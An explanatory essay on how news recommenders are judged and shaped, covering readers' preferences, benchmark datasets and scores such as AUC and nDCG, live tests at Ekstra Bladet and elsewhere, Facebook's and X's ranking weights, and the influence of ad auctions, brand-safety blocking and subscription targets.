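People's tastes can also adapt to what they are able to get. The philosopher Jon Elster called such tastes adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book titled after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox lost interest only because it couldn't reach the grapes, its indifference doesn't show that it is well off without them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related argument about the media in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that freedom involves getting what one already wants and also requires good conditions for forming preferences, including encounters with subjects one would not have chosen.

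Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chen and Yang gave Chinese university students temporary free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone barely changed how much foreign news the students read. But those who were also briefly encouraged to read it developed a lasting demand for it and learned politically sensitive information. Their earlier lack of interest seems to have come partly from habit and unfamiliarity.

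A recommender trained on the students' first weeks of access would have predicted that they didn't want foreign news. The same could happen with council news in a town whose newspaper stopped covering the council years ago. But someone who has read plenty of council news and now skips it may find it boring. Offering a subject for a while, then seeing whether demand lasts, helps to distinguish unfamiliarity from lack of interest. This also influences readers, so it raises the same question as Bob's case, but it is easier to defend when people know about it and can decline.

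### What can readers still judge?

People who can't say in advance what news they want can often judge a story once they have read it, even if they don't know why they opened it. Economists call news an experience good because its quality only becomes clear when people read it. In the Sogou NewsFeed study, for example, readers told good stories from poor ones more clearly after reading them. A reader might never think to ask for a long report on school budgets and still be glad to have read one.

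Letting readers say what news they want can also help them. In the field experiments by Chopra and colleagues, when people could customise their news, they read articles that better matched their stated preferences, and they were more satisfied. Capozza and colleagues note that these readers didn't read more, so a publisher that looked only at engagement would have seen no benefit.

Judgements made after reading are also limited, because they cover only the stories someone has opened and can't show what the reader missed. Capozza and colleagues add that the wording of a question can affect the answers. A conspiracy theorist who was satisfied with the recommended stories would also rate the recommender highly, even if those stories were false.

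Even so, readers' uncertainty about what they want doesn't entitle anyone else to substitute their own preferences. Editors, developers and executives are just as prone to misread their own motives, and they often have a stake in the result. Editors who claim to know what readers need must support that claim with evidence about the news, such as its accuracy or its consequences for readers, and not only with evidence that readers are confused.

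A news site still has to put its stories in some order, and when a reader has no view about foreign news, it has to decide how much to include. It can choose a starting amount, vary it, ask readers afterwards whether they were glad they read the stories, and let them change the amount. The objection to overriding readers is much stronger when they have a firm preference based on experience. The Danish football fan who disliked FCK knew the club well, and the research on introspection would not justify sending her more news about it.

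## How do developers' metrics and benchmarks affect what is recommended?

Developers usually choose between several versions of a recommender. They begin with an offline test, in which each version ranks stories from old logs and the developers compare its rankings with what readers clicked at the time. The best versions go on to a live test, or A/B test, which assigns visitors at random to different versions and compares how they behave. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, explains that developers use offline tests to shortlist versions because live tests are costly and typically take weeks.

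Developers' metrics and benchmarks determine which recommender readers get. If developers judge by clicks, they may drop a version before anyone has used it, even if readers would have found it more satisfying.

### What do the public datasets record?

Most academic researchers have no news site to run live tests on, so they compare their recommenders on a benchmark, a fixed dataset with an agreed way of scoring. *MIND* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) released data from Microsoft News, and *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) did the same for the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet. Another well-known dataset, Adressa, comes from the Norwegian newspaper Adresseavisen.

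| Dataset | Where the data come from | Users | Articles | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | Homepage of an American news aggregator, six weeks in 2019 | 1,000,000 | 161,013 | Stories displayed on each visit, which ones the user clicked, and the user's earlier clicks |
| Adressa | A newspaper's website, ten weeks | 3,083,438 | 48,486 | Clicks, with reading time, location, device and subscription status |
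| EB-NeRD | A newspaper's website, six weeks in 2023 | 1,103,602 | 125,541 | Stories on the screen and clicks, with reading time, scrolling, device and subscription status; age, gender and postcode for some users |

MIND and EB-NeRD include only people with at least five clicks during the period studied. A recommender could therefore do well on either dataset and still serve occasional visitors badly.

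EB-NeRD shuffles the list of stories from each visit to remove the effect of position, so a program can't score well by copying the layout of the page. But readers saw the stories in their original order, so the top ones probably still got extra clicks, and researchers can no longer tell which clicks those were.

None of the three datasets includes readers' stated interests. Higley, Burke and colleagues know of no public news dataset that does (*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, 2025). A researcher who built a recommender around what readers ask for would have no standard way to show that it worked.

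### How does a ranking get its score?

Two of the usual scores are AUC and nDCG. AUC stands for "area under the curve". To calculate it, researchers pair every story the reader clicked with every story the reader left unclicked, and count how often the program ranked the clicked one higher:

AUC = (pairs with the clicked story ahead) ÷ (all pairs)

A random order scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1, though researchers often multiply the result by 100.

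nDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more weight to the top of the list. Each clicked story adds 1/log₂(position + 1) to a total, and researchers divide this total by the highest one possible. They often count only the first five or ten positions.

Suppose a site displayed six stories and the reader clicked only the football report. Researchers hide that click and have a program rank the six stories. With a single click, the highest possible total is 1, so a program that ranks the report first gets an nDCG of 1. One that ranks it third gets 1/log₂(4), or 0.5. This second program's AUC is 0.6, because it ranks the report ahead of three of the other five stories.

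| Position of the clicked story | AUC | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.36 |

The scores would be the same if the reader had hated the football report. They also depend on what the old site displayed. Suppose the reader would have valued a story about a school closure more, but the site never showed it. In a test that ranks every available article, the school story counts as unclicked. A new recommender that puts it first and the football report second gets an nDCG of 0.63, while one that puts football first gets 1. MIND and EB-NeRD avoid this error by having recommenders rank only the stories that the site displayed, but this excludes the school story from the ranking.

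*Personalized News Recommendation* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that click-based scores may not reflect readers' experience, and that earlier recommenders usually influenced the data researchers use to test new ones.

Averaging adds another bias. Researchers typically score each visit and then average over all visits, so someone who visits a hundred times counts a hundred times as much as someone who visits once. A recommender tuned to this average will tend to suit a site's heaviest users.

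### Similar scores, different news

The RecSys Challenge, an annual contest for developers of recommenders, used the Ekstra Bladet data in 2024. *RecSys Challenge 2024* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) reports that 145 teams took part. The winning team's AUC was 89.24 and the runner-up's was 88.15.

The organisers also had the programs choose five stories per user from the same 250 new articles. The winner's selections were 42 per cent news and 5 per cent entertainment, while the runner-up's were 4 per cent news and 36 per cent entertainment. ("News" is one of the newspaper's categories, alongside others such as sport and crime.) If Ekstra Bladet had adopted whichever program scored higher, a difference of about one point would have determined whether about two-fifths of its recommendations were news or almost none were.

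The two programs can't both have matched readers' tastes equally well when choosing from the 250 articles, unless readers didn't mind which ones they got. The scores came from an easier task in the main contest, where the programs ranked the stories already on a reader's screen, with about ten unclicked stories for each clicked one. A program may do that well and still be poor at choosing which of 250 new articles to put on the screen.

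The scores were also too high. During the contest, participants discovered that some of the data contained information from the future, such as how popular an article would become. The organisers allowed teams to use it, because a ban would have been hard to enforce, but asked them to report their results without it. Without it, the winning team's AUC fell from 88.64 to 76.99, the lowest among the six teams whose results the organisers list, and the runner-up's fell from 88.15 to 82.20. Teams ran this check in different ways, so the new scores aren't a reliable ranking, but the winning program may have come first because it made the best use of information that no working recommender could have.

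Some groups of readers also count for more than others in the scores. Among the users in the 250-article comparison who had given their gender, 28,404 were men and 5,030 were women. The best 32 entries recommended less sport to women than to men, by 6.3 percentage points on average. This could reflect a real difference in what men and women read. But if the contest as a whole had a similar ratio of men to women, a program that served women badly would lose few points.

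### Do offline scores predict live results?

In *ZoRRO*, a later study from the same newspaper, Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues (2026) compared a simple program of the same name with NRMS, a neural network that learns from past clicks which articles suit which readers. ZoRRO needs no training. It scores a new article by adding up how closely it resembles those the reader has opened, and lowers the score as the article gets older. On the EB-NeRD benchmark, ZoRRO had an AUC of 63.80 and NRMS had 62.46.

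In November 2024, the researchers ran both on Ekstra Bladet's website for six days, with more than 200,000 users each. This time NRMS did better. Readers clicked on 4.33 per cent of its recommendations, 4.19 per cent of ZoRRO's and 2.96 per cent of those from a list of the most popular articles. The researchers suggest that the benchmark favoured recent stories because many of its clicks came from the front page, while the live recommendations appeared further down.

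| | ZoRRO | NRMS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the benchmark | 63.80 | 62.46 |
| Click rate in the live test | 4.19% | 4.33% |
| Share of news in the live test | 47.2% | 21.3% |
| Share of sport in the live test | 27.1% | 41.1% |

A newspaper that chose its recommender by click rate would pick NRMS to gain 1.4 extra clicks per thousand recommendations. Its readers would get less than half as much news and far more sport, even though nobody at the newspaper had chosen that mix. The click rates are weak evidence that readers preferred either mix. To find out, the newspaper would have to ask them or see which group kept coming back.

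Offline tests can also underrate a program. Holzleitner and colleagues describe an experiment on the Swiss site swissinfo.ch in which offline tests significantly underestimated how well a new method would do with live readers. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that offline scores at the image-sharing service predicted the effect of past changes on clicks very well, but poorly predicted the effect on how often people saved an image, which was the company's main measure of success. This suggests that an offline score is most useful when it measures nearly the same thing as the live test.

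Live tests have a problem too, because their results depend on what developers choose to measure. In 2010, Google News tested a new recommender on 10,000 users. Holzleitner and colleagues report that clicks on the recommended stories rose by 30 per cent, but clicks on the homepage as a whole did not increase, so the recommendations seem to have drawn readers away from other parts of the page. People also visited 14 per cent more often, which may mean that they liked the new recommender.

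In a month-long test at Aftenposten, Holzleitner and colleagues compared the newspaper's existing ranking, which was the same for everyone, with one that included a personal score. Readers who got the personalised version clicked more, scrolled less, spent longer on the articles they opened and read a wider range of articles. Together, these results are better evidence than a higher click rate alone, which teasing headlines could produce.

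Outsiders can rarely check a company's live tests. For this reason, Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, expect offline tests to remain the main research method, even though they call such tests an imperfect proxy. They also find that researchers often copy flawed test designs from earlier papers without question.

### Building a newsletter from published research

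Higley and colleagues learned how useful this research is in practice when they built POPROX, a service that lets academics test recommenders with real readers. Since January 2025, it has emailed subscribers a daily selection of stories from the Associated Press news agency.

The POPROX team needed a recommender before it had any subscribers to learn from, so it trained NRMS on MIND, which records the clicks of people who visited Microsoft's homepage in the autumn of 2019. This worked well enough to start the newsletter, but it also meant that those clicks influenced which stories subscribers saw in 2025. The recommender seems to favour some topics over others, and the team suspects that an imbalance in the old data is the cause.

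Subscribers can rate their interest in 14 topics, from "not at all interested" to "very interested". Many commercial news apps offer something similar, but the team could not find any research on news recommendation that used such ratings. It improvised by feeding NRMS a written definition of each topic as if it were a headline. It also lacked a good way to measure whether the newsletter reflected subscribers' ratings, because few offline scores account for them. The team relied largely on "taste-testing", or looking at the recommendations and judging whether they seemed right.

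Evaluation methods have even helped keep the POPROX newsletter in a format that may not be the best one for readers. POPROX sends a single ranked list, whereas newspapers divide their stories into sections and many news apps show "Top News" above "For You". Higley and colleagues would like to try sections, but they hesitate because the standard offline tests only work for single lists and the researchers who use POPROX rely on those tests.

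Surveys could help, especially since many subscribers read the headlines and never click. But few people answered the short weekly survey, and the team is considering an incentive. Higley and colleagues blame part of the gap between research and practice on the "horse race" to top a benchmark on a narrow task. A developer who spends a year raising an AUC by a point may produce a program that can't use a reader's stated interests, because that flaw doesn't lower the score.

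### How did a Danish newsroom judge its recommender?

Newsrooms that build their own recommenders also have to decide what counts as a good recommendation. In *Designing What's News*, Schjøtt Hansen and Hartley (2021) followed one such project from May 2019 to September 2020 at a large regional news company in Denmark, which they call MedieHuset.

Chris, a data scientist, showed one of the researchers a spreadsheet that listed users' past clicks above an algorithm's recommendations. The recommendations came from a related project that used the same basic algorithm to suggest commercial deals. Chris and the researcher tried to judge whether the recommendations were good, but could do little more than look for similarities with the past clicks.

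Carl, an editor, later made a similar spreadsheet for news and was pleased that the recommended articles came from the categories each user had read most. This check would catch serious faults, such as random recommendations. But it can't identify a good recommendation on a new subject, because an article looks worse the more it differs from what the user has read. Someone who read about football because little else was on the page would get more football, and those recommendations would look good in the spreadsheet.

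Carl also had doubts when the algorithm followed clicks too closely. One user had read a lot of sport and so received a lot of it, but the company saw its mission as supporting local democracy. Carl suggested a filter to make half of the articles local. This is easy to program, but it controls only the amount of local content. A list could meet the target with five reports of minor traffic accidents and leave out the council's budget.

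The team also had to decide when an article was too old to recommend. MedieHuset's websites were mainly chronological, so articles moved down the page as new ones arrived, but the algorithm might recommend an article from any date. Chris proposed using an article's traffic to decide when it had expired. Carl objected that a report about a traffic jam could then still be recommended after the jam had cleared, and wanted journalists to give each article a lifetime in hours. Chris replied that journalists might choose long lifetimes to get more views.

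Editors planned to keep control of the top positions, but they had little part in the early design. At the first workshop, staff mainly from the IT and data departments drew the system they envisioned and left editors and journalists out of the drawing. When the researchers asked about this, someone added a sticky note labelled "journalist" in the corner. The data scientists chose the input data, mostly clicks and reading times that the company already collected, and editors rarely questioned the choice. Chris described the choice as "a little off the shelf". Convenience therefore strongly influenced which reader preferences the system could take into account.

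The study shows how an editorial aim can become a percentage or a number of hours because the program needs a numeric value. It covers one company during development, so it can't show how readers responded to the finished recommender or how common these practices are.

### One target for a whole company

Large platforms also set targets that apply to many teams. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and relatives. It called these conversations "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, and news to fall from about 5 per cent of the feed to 4 per cent.

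Facebook used a points system to count meaningful interactions, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021. A like was worth one point, a simple reshare five and a substantial comment thirty, so an angry argument could score as many points as a friendly conversation. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational to attract comments and shares.

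The points also influenced which changes Facebook would accept. Its staff had found that they could reduce misinformation by no longer favouring posts that the system predicted people would reshare widely. Facebook made this change for posts about politics and health. According to the *Journal*, an April 2020 memo records that Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it to other subjects if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the measure Facebook had introduced to make the feed better for users.

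Facebook has also changed the amount of political content for everyone at once. In February 2021, it began showing less, first in tests in a few countries, and said that users had asked for this. In 2024, its parent company, Meta, stopped recommending political posts from unfamiliar accounts on Instagram and Threads unless users opted in. Meta reversed course in January 2025, calling the earlier approach blunt and saying that people wanted political content again. It announced that it would rank political posts from followed accounts more like other posts.

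Both decisions could have suited the average user and still been wrong for millions of others. If 60% of users want less politics and 40% want the same amount, cutting it for everyone gives the 40% less than they want. Meta had enough data to treat the two groups differently, and in 2025 it promised a more personalised approach. But it planned to rely partly on what people view and like, and in the Twitter audit, of the posts that engagement ranking chose, users least wanted the political ones.

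### What do X's published weights reveal?

X has published more about its ranking formula than other large platforms. In March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it released parts of its code, which its owner, Elon Musk, presented as transparency (Fortune, 2023). CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that many key parameters were missing, but a document released with the code gave weights for different reactions. A like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the post's author answered counted 75 times as much as a retweet.

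In January 2026, X published the code for a new system based on Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI. Musk called the algorithm "dumb" and promised to update the code every four weeks, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. X released the weights on 13 August. Antipov (2026) pointed out in the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it.

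X has kept adjusting the weights since. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a summary of the code from early December 2026 by a user, Mick, lists weights of 0.708 for a like, 20 for a share and −55.72 for marking a post "not interested". The "not interested" weight was −43.2 in August and has become more negative in four steps.

The penalty for a "not interested" mark is almost 79 times the weight of a like, but X multiplies each weight by the predicted chance of the reaction, and few people mark a post "not interested". An invented example shows what the change since August can do if the other weights stay at their December values.

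| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 4% | 6% |
| Chance of a share | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Score with August's penalty | 0.067 | 0.076 |
| Score with December's penalty | 0.060 | 0.051 |

Post B ranks above post A in August but below it in December, although the reader and the predictions are the same. The new order may well be an improvement, since "not interested" is one of the few ways users can tell X what they don't want. But the published code includes the new penalty without the evidence for it, so outsiders can't tell whether X raised it because users were happier in a test, because they stayed longer, or for some other reason.

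X has also had to respond to people who write posts to suit its formula. Mick reports that X labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and that X describes the label as stopping predicted replies from counting towards their ranking. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick can't confirm that the rule is active. Another rule, which X has written but not turned on, would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70 per cent if they get more than seven reposts per 100 likes. X calls this measure "negativity". It might catch some angry posts, but it might also catch storm warnings, which people may be readier to repost than to like.

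### Is beating random selection enough?

Developers can argue that readers would rather have stories ranked by behaviour than selected at random, and the evidence supports them. On the EB-NeRD benchmark, a random order had an AUC of 49.98, while ranking by past clicks alone reached 59.70. In Ekstra Bladet's live test, the better personalised recommender got 46 per cent more clicks than the list of popular articles. Readers' behaviour helps predict what they will want to open, and a site that ignored it would waste much of their time.

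However, random selection is a very weak baseline. Of the 250 new articles in the RecSys Challenge comparison, 38 per cent were automatically generated, a category that includes the house sales that puzzled some Danish readers. Almost any sensible method should improve on a random choice from these articles. Yet the contest's NRMS entry, which beat random selection with an AUC of 61.03, filled 44.6 per cent of its recommendations with automatically generated articles, more than random selection would have.

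The comparison also tends to use clicks both to train the recommender and to judge it, so it can't show whether readers would have been more satisfied with something else. And it doesn't show that readers are better off with a recommender than without one, since more tempting stories can keep people reading longer than they meant to.

A site has better options than random selection, including an editor's front page and a ranking based on readers' ratings. Suppose 10 readers in 100 find a story they are glad to have read in a random list, and 30 in 100 find one in a list based on clicks. The developers can truthfully report that they have tripled the number of satisfied readers. If a list based on ratings would have satisfied 50, they will find out only by including it in the test.

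## How much influence do advertisers and revenue targets have?

A ranking formula can serve advertisers even if it contains no term for advertising, because a company funded by advertising has good reason to choose the formula that keeps people on its site longest. Money can also influence the news more openly, when places in a feed are sold or some stories are more profitable than others. Depending on how it does so, it may change the order of news stories, the material around them, or which stories journalists produce.

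### How does an advertisement get into a feed?

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta runs an automatic auction to choose the next advertisement, and the highest bidder doesn't always win. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Meta combines the bid with the likelihood that the user will engage with the advertisement and with the advertisement's quality and relevance. A simplified version of the score is:

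total value = bid × predicted chance of the desired response + adjustment for quality

The advertiser chooses the response it wants, such as a click or a purchase. Meta's *Bidding overview* explains that the predicted chance of getting this response helps to determine the "effective bid". Suppose a mattress company bids 200 cents for a click and a local theatre bids 80, and a reader has a 1 per cent chance of clicking on the mattress ad and a 3 per cent chance of clicking on the theatre ad. Before any adjustment for quality, the mattress ad scores 2 cents and the theatre ad 2.4, so the theatre wins.

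The reader's interests therefore help determine which advertisement appears, but they have less effect on how many appear. Companies call the share of posts that are advertisements the "ad load". In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a competition case that Meta won, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta sets the ad load separately for each user, based partly on how often the person clicks on advertisements and how much advertisements reduce the person's use of the app. If two readers dislike advertisements equally but only one would close the app because of them, the other is likely to see more.

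The ad auction leaves the news stories in the same order but pushes them all down the page. If 20 per cent of the posts in a feed are ads, someone who looks at 50 posts sees only 40 that aren't ads, and so misses a council story that the recommender ranked 45th.

### What do advertisements cost readers?

Since 2013, Facebook has kept advertisements out of the feeds of a randomly chosen 0.5 per cent of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this experiment to measure how much advertisements reduce Facebook's value to its users. In 2022, the researchers offered each of 53,083 people from both groups between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. People knew that some of those who accepted would really be paid. The estimated sum that half the users would accept was $31.04 among those who saw advertisements and $31.95 among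 those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This evidence that advertisements are harmless is weaker than it seems. The 95 per cent confidence interval includes losses of up to $3.06 a month for the typical user, and Facebook's average revenue at the time was $3.18 per user per month worldwide. Advertisements could therefore have cost users nearly as much as they earned Facebook. Four of the seven authors were Meta employees, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

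Advertisements had a clearer effect on behaviour. People who saw them spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook, so people without them spent about 10 per cent more. The court cited a figure of 7 per cent from Meta's evidence and quoted internal messages that described advertisements as a "tax" on engagement, but concluded that users mind them only slightly. Meta estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80 per cent would increase their use of Facebook by only 3 per cent. In Europe, where regulators require Meta to offer versions without advertisements, fewer than 0.01 per cent of users had subscribed to one, at a cost of €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 in the apps.

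Smaller changes can also affect how people use a feed. *Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (2023) compared batches of posts with different numbers of advertisements. When a batch contained two advertisements instead of none, people engaged less and were more likely to leave, but short-term revenue rose. Moving a single advertisement from sixth place to second had similar effects.

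A company can avoid some of this loss without giving up much income. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a 66-day randomised experiment on a search service. Extra advertisements earned a lot on searches where they often led to a purchase or another result the advertiser wanted, but little or nothing where they rarely did. A program that varied the number of advertisements from search to search earned about as much as one that always showed many, and it preserved more of the useful results of searching. A news site that shows the same number of advertisements on every page may likewise be annoying some readers for almost no extra income.

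### The boxes under articles

Many news sites place a box of links under each article, with a heading such as "Recommended for you". Some links lead to the publisher's own journalism and others are advertisements. Taboola, which supplies these boxes, works with about 14,000 websites, apps and other partners, including NBC News and Yahoo, according to its annual report to American regulators for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Historically, about a third of the clicks on its recommendations have gone to editorial items.

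To choose an advertisement, Taboola predicts how likely the reader is to click and how likely a click is to lead to a sale or another result. It combines these predictions with the advertiser's bid to calculate what each advertisement is worth. Taboola shares the income with the publisher. It writes that its "ultimate measure of success in recommending ads is achieving the Advertiser's goals". Readers' interests still matter because people rarely click on advertisements that don't interest them.

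A recommendation box that mixes articles with advertisements could pass over what the reader is more likely to want. In an invented example, a reader who has just finished an article about insomnia has a 5 per cent chance of opening the newspaper's follow-up, which would earn 1 cent from advertisements on the next page, and a 1 per cent chance of clicking on a pillow advertisement that pays 30 cents. On average, the follow-up would earn 0.05 cents each time it appears, and the pillow advertisement 0.3 cents. A publisher that chose by immediate income would show the pillow advertisement, although the reader is five times as likely to open the article.

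This way of choosing advertisements can also favour those disguised as journalism. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which advertisements that blended in with a site's own content got two to three times as many clicks as conventional ones. If a program multiplies the bid by the predicted chance of a click, an advertisement that readers mistake for journalism will score higher than one they recognise as an advertisement with the same bid, unless someone penalises the disguise.

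Papadogiannakis and colleagues collected about 186,000 advertisement addresses over five months from 450 news sites in 59 countries. They looked for links to "problematic advertorials", pages that imitate articles and show signs of deception, such as invented testimonials, or of a security risk. About one news site in three carried such links, including the Guardian and CNN. Some of the advertisements that led to these pages appeared among a site's own articles and looked almost the same as them. Of the advertorials, 44 per cent covered sensitive subjects such as health products.

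Taboola says that publishers can refuse types of advertiser and that its reviewers checked more than ten million items in the last quarter of 2025. Its boxes affect which links readers see at the end of an article, when many people decide what to read next, and each advertisement there takes a place that could have gone to a story. The boxes don't affect the order of a newspaper's front page.

### The stories that advertisers avoid

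Advertisers often pay to keep their ads away from distressing or controversial material. A brand-safety company scans a web page's text and rates its risk in categories such as violence, drugs and hate speech. When a reader opens the page, the advertiser's bidding software checks the rating and doesn't bid if the page falls outside the advertiser's limits. With fewer bidders, the publisher is likely to earn less from the visit.

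News is especially likely to fall outside these limits. Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, collected the ratings that three leading companies gave to 4,352 articles on popular news sites. Of these articles, 44 per cent were rated unsafe by at least one company, rising to 52 per cent on sites that concentrate on breaking and general news. Among articles that all three had rated, the companies disagreed about safety 42 per cent of the time. A newspaper therefore can't easily predict which stories will lose money, and an editor who wanted to avoid the loss would find it hard to know what to cut.

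An unsafe rating doesn't show how much advertising an article lost, because each advertiser decides what to avoid. A cruder method is to block pages that contain certain words. Integral Ad Science, one of the companies in the audit, tested a typical list of blocked words on Reuters pages that its own software had rated suitable for advertising. AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* reports that the list would have blocked 54 per cent of the suitable news pages. The list would also have blocked a story about a film shoot because the web address contained the word "shot". Reach, the largest publisher in the United Kingdom, told The Media Leader that such lists had wrongly flagged 45 per cent of its coverage of the Euro 2024 football final.

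Perhaps few of these pages lose all their advertising. The Reuters test involved no real campaigns, and Integral Ad Science says that keywords alone now block only 0.25 per cent of the advertisements it handles. But a Reuters manager told AdExchanger that most advertisers still use extensive keyword lists. Both companies stand to gain from their claims, since Reuters wants more advertising and Integral Ad Science sells a more sophisticated alternative to keyword blocking.

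The best-known estimate of the income publishers lose when keyword lists block safe pages also comes from an interested party. *Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019) was commissioned by the technology vendor CHEQ and carried out with the University of Baltimore. Smith and colleagues give its estimate for American news publishers as $2.8 billion in 2019, compared with the $12 billion those publishers received in digital advertising income. Brand-safety companies have since moved from keyword lists towards software that interprets the whole page, so the figure is a poor guide to losses today.

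Advertisers may gain little from avoiding hard news. Press Gazette's *Advertiser blocklist spread during pandemic and have only got worse*, a comment piece from 2026, describes a study of more than 22,000 adults in which advertisements beside stories about war, politics or crime worked as well as those beside sport or entertainment. HarrisX, the research firm behind the study, belongs to an advertising group. In a separate poll, 42 per cent of advertisers said they would not relax their settings.

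A story's income affects its place on the page only if the site ranks stories by income. Suppose a report on a shooting has a 6 per cent chance of being opened, a restaurant review has a 5 per cent chance, and each earns 2 cents per opening. A site that ranks by expected income puts the report first, because it earns an average of 0.12 cents each time it is shown, compared with 0.10 cents for the review. If blocking by advertisers halves what the report earns per opening, its average falls to 0.06 cents and the review moves above it. On a site that ranks by clicks, the report stays first but earns less.

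Over time, lost advertising income could still affect what readers see by making some journalism harder to afford. Fortune's *Advertising in news is good business despite brand safety fearmongering* (2025) argues that falling advertising income forces newsrooms to lay off journalists or close. This is plausible, but the commentary does not measure the link. A newspaper may also keep a crime reporter whose work earns little from advertising because that work attracts subscribers.

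### Engagement without a request from advertisers

Advertisers can also influence the order of stories without asking for anything. Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter*, a 2022 policy paper, argues that social media companies rank for engagement because it correlates closely with advertising income. The arithmetic for a feed is simple:

income per visit = posts seen × share that are advertisements × income per advertisement

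If a fifth of the posts in a feed are advertisements worth 1 cent each, a reader who looks at 100 posts brings in 20 cents. A new ranking that keeps the reader scrolling for 110 posts raises that to 22 cents, even if the ranking program uses no information about advertisers. Whenever engagement and readers' approval diverge, as they did for political posts on Twitter, a company that depends on this income has a reason to rank posts by engagement.

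Moving stories up to prolong visits is a much more serious challenge to readers' preferences than a visible advertisement. Readers can recognise an advertisement and scroll past it, but they can't tell which stories the program moved up for this reason. The practice also affects every place in the feed, including those that no advertiser has bought.

Many recommenders might keep ranking by engagement even without advertising, because it is convenient. The academics who built the POPROX newsletter, for example, started with a program trained on clicks because those were the data they had.

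Facebook's experiment can't show how much advertising influences the feed. It removed the advertisements from some people's feeds, but the remaining posts were still ranked by a system Meta had built for a business funded by advertising. A fairer comparison would give one group a feed tuned to advertising income and another a feed tuned to what users say they value, then follow both groups for years.

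Advertising also limits how far Meta pursues engagement. People stay on the site longer when they see no advertisements, but Meta accepts the lost time in return for advertising income, which the court puts at $161 billion for 2024. Engagement is therefore partly a means of earning money.

The court describes advertisers competing for separate ad slots, and Taboola describes tuning its editorial recommendations to publishers' goals. Neither document gives evidence on whether advertisers privately ask companies to move particular news stories up or down, or how often such requests succeed.

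### Does ranking for subscriptions serve readers better?

A publisher that sells subscriptions can also earn money from a story when it leads a reader to subscribe. Taboola says it can tune editorial recommendations to a publisher's goals, including subscriptions, newsletter sign-ups and the length of visits. The next table compares two stories on an invented site where a new subscription is worth $60.

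| | Celebrity quarrel | Council investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening | 10% | 4% |
| Advertising income per opening | 1.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Openings that lead to a subscription | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected advertising income each time the site shows the story | 0.15 cents | 0.02 cents |
| Expected subscription income each time the site shows the story | 0.006 cents | 0.24 cents |

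The celebrity story earns more from advertising, but the investigation earns enough more from subscriptions to rank first when the site adds the two kinds of income, with 0.26 cents against 0.156 cents. This ranking would suit readers who value local reporting more than their clicks suggest. The paywall study by Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer found that many readers do.

Subscription income is still an imperfect measure of what readers want. It gives no weight to someone who values an investigation but can't afford to subscribe. A site can also credit the wrong story, because the article a person was reading when they signed up may be only the last of thirty that persuaded them. If the site counts new subscriptions but not cancellations, it will favour stories that attract new subscribers over those that keep existing ones satisfied.

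A site that ranks for subscriptions will also tend to focus on its most loyal readers. In *How to build an audience* (2015), a Columbia Journalism Review article about James Webster's work, Ann Friedman reports that about 20 per cent of users account for about 80 per cent of viewing at outlets as different as PBS and Fox News. Many publications were already trying to turn these users into paying subscribers. She suggests asking loyal users what they want and combining their answers with data on their clicks.

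Taboola's description shows that publishers can buy this kind of ranking, but it doesn't show how many do or how the ranking changes the mix of stories. The ranking directly affects the order of recommended stories. It could also influence which stories the newspaper produces if the editors who assign reporters see the figures.

### Can a publisher afford to displease its readers?

One argument against the claim that advertisers have more influence than readers is that advertisers pay only for an audience. A publisher that annoys its readers will lose them, and then its advertisers. On this view, seeking income makes companies attend to readers' preferences.

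Meta's conduct partly supports this. According to an internal document, the company would increase its ad load only when the quality of its advertisements was rising. The US District Court inferred that Meta had probably already been showing people as many advertisements as they would tolerate, so it could profitably add more only by making them less annoying. In a brief, the Federal Trade Commission, which brought the case, argued that Meta had tripled the number of advertisements shown to American users "without material reduction in use" (FTC, 2025). The FTC took this as a sign that users had no alternative. The court rejected this argument, citing better advertisements and better apps.

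But if the court is right, Meta can choose whatever earns the most, as long as readers tolerate it. A feed that people barely tolerate may keep as many users as one they love, so readers' ability to leave protects them from the worst treatment but doesn't ensure that they get the ranking they would choose.

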